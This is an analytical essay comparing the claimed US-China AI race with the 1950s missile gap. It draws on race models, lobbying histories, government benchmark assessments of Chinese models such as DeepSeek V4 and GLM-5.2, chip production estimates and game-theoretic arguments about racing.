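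Belfield and Ruhl then wrote a short article for policymakers, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in July 2022. Ruhl recounts their collaboration in a forum post of the same name. The article is more careful than the essay. Belfield and Ruhl say that some sprints are justified, and that even a mistaken one need not be harmful. They borrow the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a build-up "poorly matched" to a state's security environment. Whether a build-up suits that environment is a better test than whether the forecast was right, because someone applying it can approve of SAC's alerts and still condemn the Minuteman build-up.

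Belfield and Ruhl also cite Missy Cummings, an AI expert who argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals may then waste money trying to match abilities that do not exist. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength in a similar way, even though missiles are easier to photograph than software.

### Does it help to know where a rival stands?

Belfield assumed that accurate information about a rival makes a race less dangerous, but in formal models it can also make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

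Take two teams, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. Let *e* be the teams' enmity, which is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster. When both teams know Δ, the leader keeps safety of

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The team behind can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Doing so is worth about *s* − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore cut its safety if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader cannot keep its own safety above Δ/*e* without being overtaken.

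Now suppose that enmity is total and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67% on average. Information raises the average risk because teams that discover they are close cut safety to almost nothing. But when the lead is greater than one half, which happens a quarter of the time, knowing about it makes the race safer.

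So Belfield's advice works best when the truth is reassuring, as it was in 1961. It could backfire if two countries learned that they were nearly level. The model also assumes that every team is racing from the start, so it leaves out the case that worried Belfield most, in which the rival has not started racing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, describes a 2022 model that includes the security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to protect itself make another feel less safe. That model is closer to Belfield's concern, because the United States could push China into racing by sprinting in the mistaken belief that China already was.

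Some of Belfield's advice has since gone into plans for a government-run AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Bulletin article and recommends that a separate body track China's progress, because the people building AGI might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. The missile gap is good evidence for this proposal, since the Air Force had the same conflict of interest.

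### The argument over race talk, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was one of the two projects that Belfield had used as a warning. On 20 November the journalist Garrison Lovely replied with *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which linked to Belfield's essay.

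A month later, in *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) made an argument against racing that does not depend on what China is doing. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a race also raises the risks of war between the great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. A rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to attack first. In the earlier calculation, assuming a decisive advantage therefore makes the sprint more dangerous as well as making a rival's victory worse.

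Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another Cambridge researcher, challenges the premise itself in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he grants that AI might at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he denies that China is acting on that belief, and he fears that American talk of a race will persuade China to start.

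In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung took up his argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The three risks in their title are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of superintelligence. On the risk of war, they point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could misjudge the balance of power. They suspect that some people promoting the race are deliberately inflating the threat from China, while others probably believe what they say. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a government that thinks it is in a decisive race.

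Participants in this later debate rarely mention the Gaither Report. Belfield names it in his subtitle, but his article with Ruhl refers only to the missile gap. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry in general terms with earlier groups that had privileged information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats.

Much of the later criticism is about lobbying. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 history by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how companies used China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan and used it to support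 every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

The most damaging story dates from 2017. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. If the story is accurate, it is closer to Thrall and Cramer's idea of threat inflation than anything in the Gaither Report is, though it is only one anecdote about one company.

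In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The ban never became law. Abiri doesn't dispute that there is a race, but argues that deregulation would be a bad way to win it, because AI advances spread to rivals within months while the loss of safety rules lasts.

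Companies clearly benefit from race talk, but that does not make it false. They also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, whereas Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Commercial interests explain this disagreement better than they explain the companies' shared belief that there is a race. Similarly, the interests of the agencies that estimated Soviet missiles explain their differences better than their shared belief. Critics of race talk have financial ties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the research organisations whose ideas shaped the Biden administration's strategy of restricting China's access to chips.

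### The case that the race is real

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in a June 2024 essay. He argued that once AI can do AI research, progress may become so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive. The leader could develop weapons that overcome even a nuclear deterrent, so a country that fell behind an authoritarian government might never catch up. A comfortable lead would also let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has likewise argued that democracies should stay ahead by building quickly and denying chips to their rivals.

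Armstrong's model partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a leader in the model takes more safety precautions when its known advantage is bigger, though a real leader might not do so. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be safe, and that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not go to war to stop an American victory. A writer in Lawfare doubts that the lead would last, because AI advances are rapidly copied and racing ahead often speeds up competitors too.

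Officials have made the case more bluntly. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. These views do not rule out negotiation. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

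The fact that China is not sprinting toward AGI now doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument either, because he expected the Chinese government to "wake up" to AGI later and become a formidable competitor, as the Soviet Union eventually did in missiles. But his warning is about what China could do, like the 1950s estimates of what the Soviet Union could do, and it becomes misleading when politicians repeat it as a description of what China is doing.

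Other analysts believe in the competition but accept only part of the story told about it. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes a barely controlled race between the two superpowers but treats the lack of control as a danger. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls the competition real but questions whether it has a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage.

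In *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whichever side puts them to military use faster. China could compete in that way without wanting superintelligence, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does not refute Estes's claim.

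## How well the parallel fits the evidence on US and Chinese AI

In 1957 American analysts could follow Soviet missile tests but could not find the launchers. Outsiders can see far more of Chinese AI because several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and test. But unreleased models, the total stock of computing power and the Chinese government's intentions remain largely hidden.

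### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested so far, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) treated the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

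*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance. DeepSeek V4 was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

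In July, CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index, which it has used to compare Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public to the release of the first public closed model that had scored at least as well. The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. It scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

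| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight models with closed models | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 64 days |
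| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 93 days |

The choice of test questions explains much of the spread. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 model looked about two months behind rather than eight. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software test, and 46% to 79% on a largely private test of abstract reasoning. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers have good reason to tune their models to the tests that customers look at.

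The estimated lag also depends on how the months are counted. Scores jump from one model to the next, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that counting from the American model just above understates the lag, while counting from the one just below overstates it. Raschka counts from the model above. CAISI fits trend lines, the method scaling01 prefers. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, which is why Raschka gives two figures for one model.

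Finally, open-weight models and Chinese models are overlapping but different groups. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, and Alibaba has sold access to some of its models without publishing the weights. The figures support a lag of roughly two to eight months for China's best public models during 2026. They do not show that the lag shrank from eight months to two, because the lowest and highest figures come from different tests.

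A single number also hides differences between skills. In July, British and American government testers scored Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 at 32.2% overall for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did relatively well at hacking, where CAISI found it level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model only four months older.

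These tests show only the minimum China can do, since a developer or a military laboratory could have something better that is unreleased. Raschka gives the same warning about American companies. Still, the tests are much better evidence than the CIA had in 1957. Khrushchev could claim a production line that didn't exist, but a company can't fake a model's abilities for long once it has published the weights.

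### What China could make and what it has made

The old confusion between possible and probable estimates is easier to find in the argument over chips. Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies that ended up at Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon inside a chip, and Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, so these were enough for about a million chips. In June Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

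An analyst could have put Huawei's chip production for 2025 at a million, 300,000 or 200,000. The million is an estimate of what was possible from the silicon alone, and it ignores the memory and packaging that a working chip also needs. Bloomberg's report implies about 300,000, which is the nearest of the three to actual production, though it rests on anonymous sources. If it is right, Kessler's upper limit of 200,000 was too low. The 600,000 for 2026 was only a plan, and quoting it as output repeats the mistake that senators made about Soviet missiles.

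Indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers were still short of chips in late 2026. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely. Losing rented Nvidia chips would do far less harm if Huawei's chips could replace them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, put together. But Zhipu and MiniMax are fairly small, and the comparison leaves out giants such as Alibaba.

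Chinese companies stay within months of rivals with much more compute partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described the growing use of distillation as a way around the chip controls. The Business Times' sources said that better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, which missed its planned November release.

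Chinese developers can improve their models by training them on the outputs of American ones, but Soviet engineers could not use American missiles to improve their own in this way. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggling or espionage. They argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, China would slow down or speed up along with the United States. That weakens the usual case for racing, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

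### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes the strongest official case that China has a plan. In a report dated 20 November, it concludes that China's release of open-weight models is a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. The committee compares this with the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks.

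Even if the committee is right, a strategy of spreading Chinese models is not the same as racing to build superintelligence. A simpler explanation for part of the behaviour is that a company short of chips gains from letting customers run its models on their own hardware.

Beijing's published priorities favour widespread use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption across the economy, including more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress both to this policy focus and to constraints on the industry. Those constraints make the evidence harder to interpret, because a government that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips might also emphasise applications.

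Some Chinese companies do want to build artificial superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the ultimate goal in a September 2025 speech. But companies in America announced such goals years before Washington showed any interest, so Wu's speech is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

The companies' troubles are more informative about what the state is doing. A government running a crash programme would presumably find chips for its best developers. Moonshot instead rents them abroad, and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and later announced plans to list in Shanghai to raise more capital. Belfield suggested watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, and these two companies still release the weights of their best models. All this counts against a state sprint that runs through the known companies. It is much weaker evidence against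 a secret project, which might itself be causing the chip shortage. The public evidence makes a Chinese sprint look unlikely, but there is less of it than there is on models, and the parallel with 1957 is closest here.

### Who gains from each story

The earlier dispute over race talk showed that American AI companies can use a close Chinese rival to argue against regulation. Anthropic has used one to argue for more government action. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that the company wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation. Those controls would also hold back competitors that sell similar work for less. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

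Chinese developers also benefit when their models appear close to the leading US ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Z.ai's market value grew from $7 billion at its January share sale to $65 billion by mid-July. Supporters of open models share this interest, though less strongly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that open models have "caught up", but also estimates that they trail by about 4.4 months.

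The officials who run export controls have the opposite interest, since a wide gap suggests that the controls work. Kessler's low estimate of Huawei's output fits this pattern. CAISI belongs to the same department, which is a reason to check its results. But it published its method, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores and tested models that anyone can download. The Air Force's rivals could not check its missile estimates in this way. People who want AI development to slow down also benefit if China looks far behind. American companies can gain from both stories, since they can use a wide gap to impress customers and investors and a narrow one to impress Congress.

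### The cost of being wrong

By 1961 the mistake had mostly cost the United States money and added to an arms build-up. A mistake about AI could do more harm in either direction. If the United States races unnecessarily, companies may skip safety work and China may start racing when it otherwise would not have. A hostile government might gain a military or economic advantage that is hard to reverse if the United States wrongly assumes there is no race.

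Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these risks do not balance, because the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for threat inflation. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If the rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. An exaggerated report of the rival's programme can lower the country's estimate of *p* below one half and start a race that neither side wanted. If racing alone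 is instead worth 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than restraint, so false reports about the rival don't change the choice.

The crux is therefore whether racing alone is worth 2 or 4. Katzke and Futerman think it is worth less than restraint, because it risks war, loss of control and concentrated power. Aschenbrenner thinks a democracy with a safe lead could manage these risks. If he is right, the race is not a trust dilemma.

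Their argument also depends on a sudden advantage. They say superintelligence would be decisive only if it produced a rapid leap in military power and defeated an enemy's nuclear deterrent. If the gains came gradually, other countries could keep up and there would be no finish line to race to, although a country could still lose ground by adopting AI slowly.

They are more optimistic about checking compliance than the evidence of 2026 warrants. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would let each side verify the other's restraint. But commercial companies have so far built the leading public models and sold access to them, so an inspector who found a large data centre would have trouble telling a forbidden project from the next commercial product.

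Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works for *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI, unlike a missile, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Critics of the analogy also note that private developers build AI and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two things are not closely alike, since it may supply concepts or show why an old policy would fail in a new setting.

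AI's economic uses make overbuilding less wasteful than it was with missiles. A surplus Minuteman missile sat in a silo, whereas a data centre built out of an exaggerated fear of China can still serve hospitals and software companies. Those uses also make falling behind more harmful, because the loss would reach well beyond the armed forces. But they do not make up for safety tests neglected in a rush. If the result is an AI that people cannot control, finding out later that China was not racing would not help.

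As with SAC in 1957, some measures make sense under almost any estimate of the rival's capabilities. Protecting model weights from theft, testing models before release and defending networks against AI-assisted attacks are useful whether China is two months or two years behind.

### How earlier claims have fared

Public claims have both underestimated and overestimated China's position. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, put the American lead at two or three years. That was much too long, since the largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months, and Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind. Schmidt erred the other way in December 2024, when he said China had caught up.

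In May 2026, after CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, The Decoder reported that the gap "keeps widening". Two months later, CAISI's next assessment implied a lag of about six months, down from eight. The claim may have been right about scores, since a gap can widen in points while it narrows in months, but it did not hold for the time lag.

Other claims overestimated China. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported on 20 July that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap to within "weeks". Raschka later measured the gap at 95 days, or nearly fourteen weeks. Dborin, in *Prediction*, expected an open model to reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best one 93 days behind.

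These claims all concern how far China is behind the United States. How fast AI is improving is a separate question, and someone who gets it badly wrong may still judge the gap correctly.

If Chinese AI follows the same path as American AI a fixed number of months later, forecasters could misjudge the pace of progress, however badly, and still be right about the lag, because faster progress raises both countries' capabilities. Expecting too little of AI in general is a mistake about the technology, unlike the missile gap, which was a mistake about Soviet forces.

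A given lag matters more when progress is faster, because the gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate of improvement. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag leaves China as far behind in capability as a six-month lag did before. A shrinking lag is therefore poor evidence that the American advantage is shrinking.
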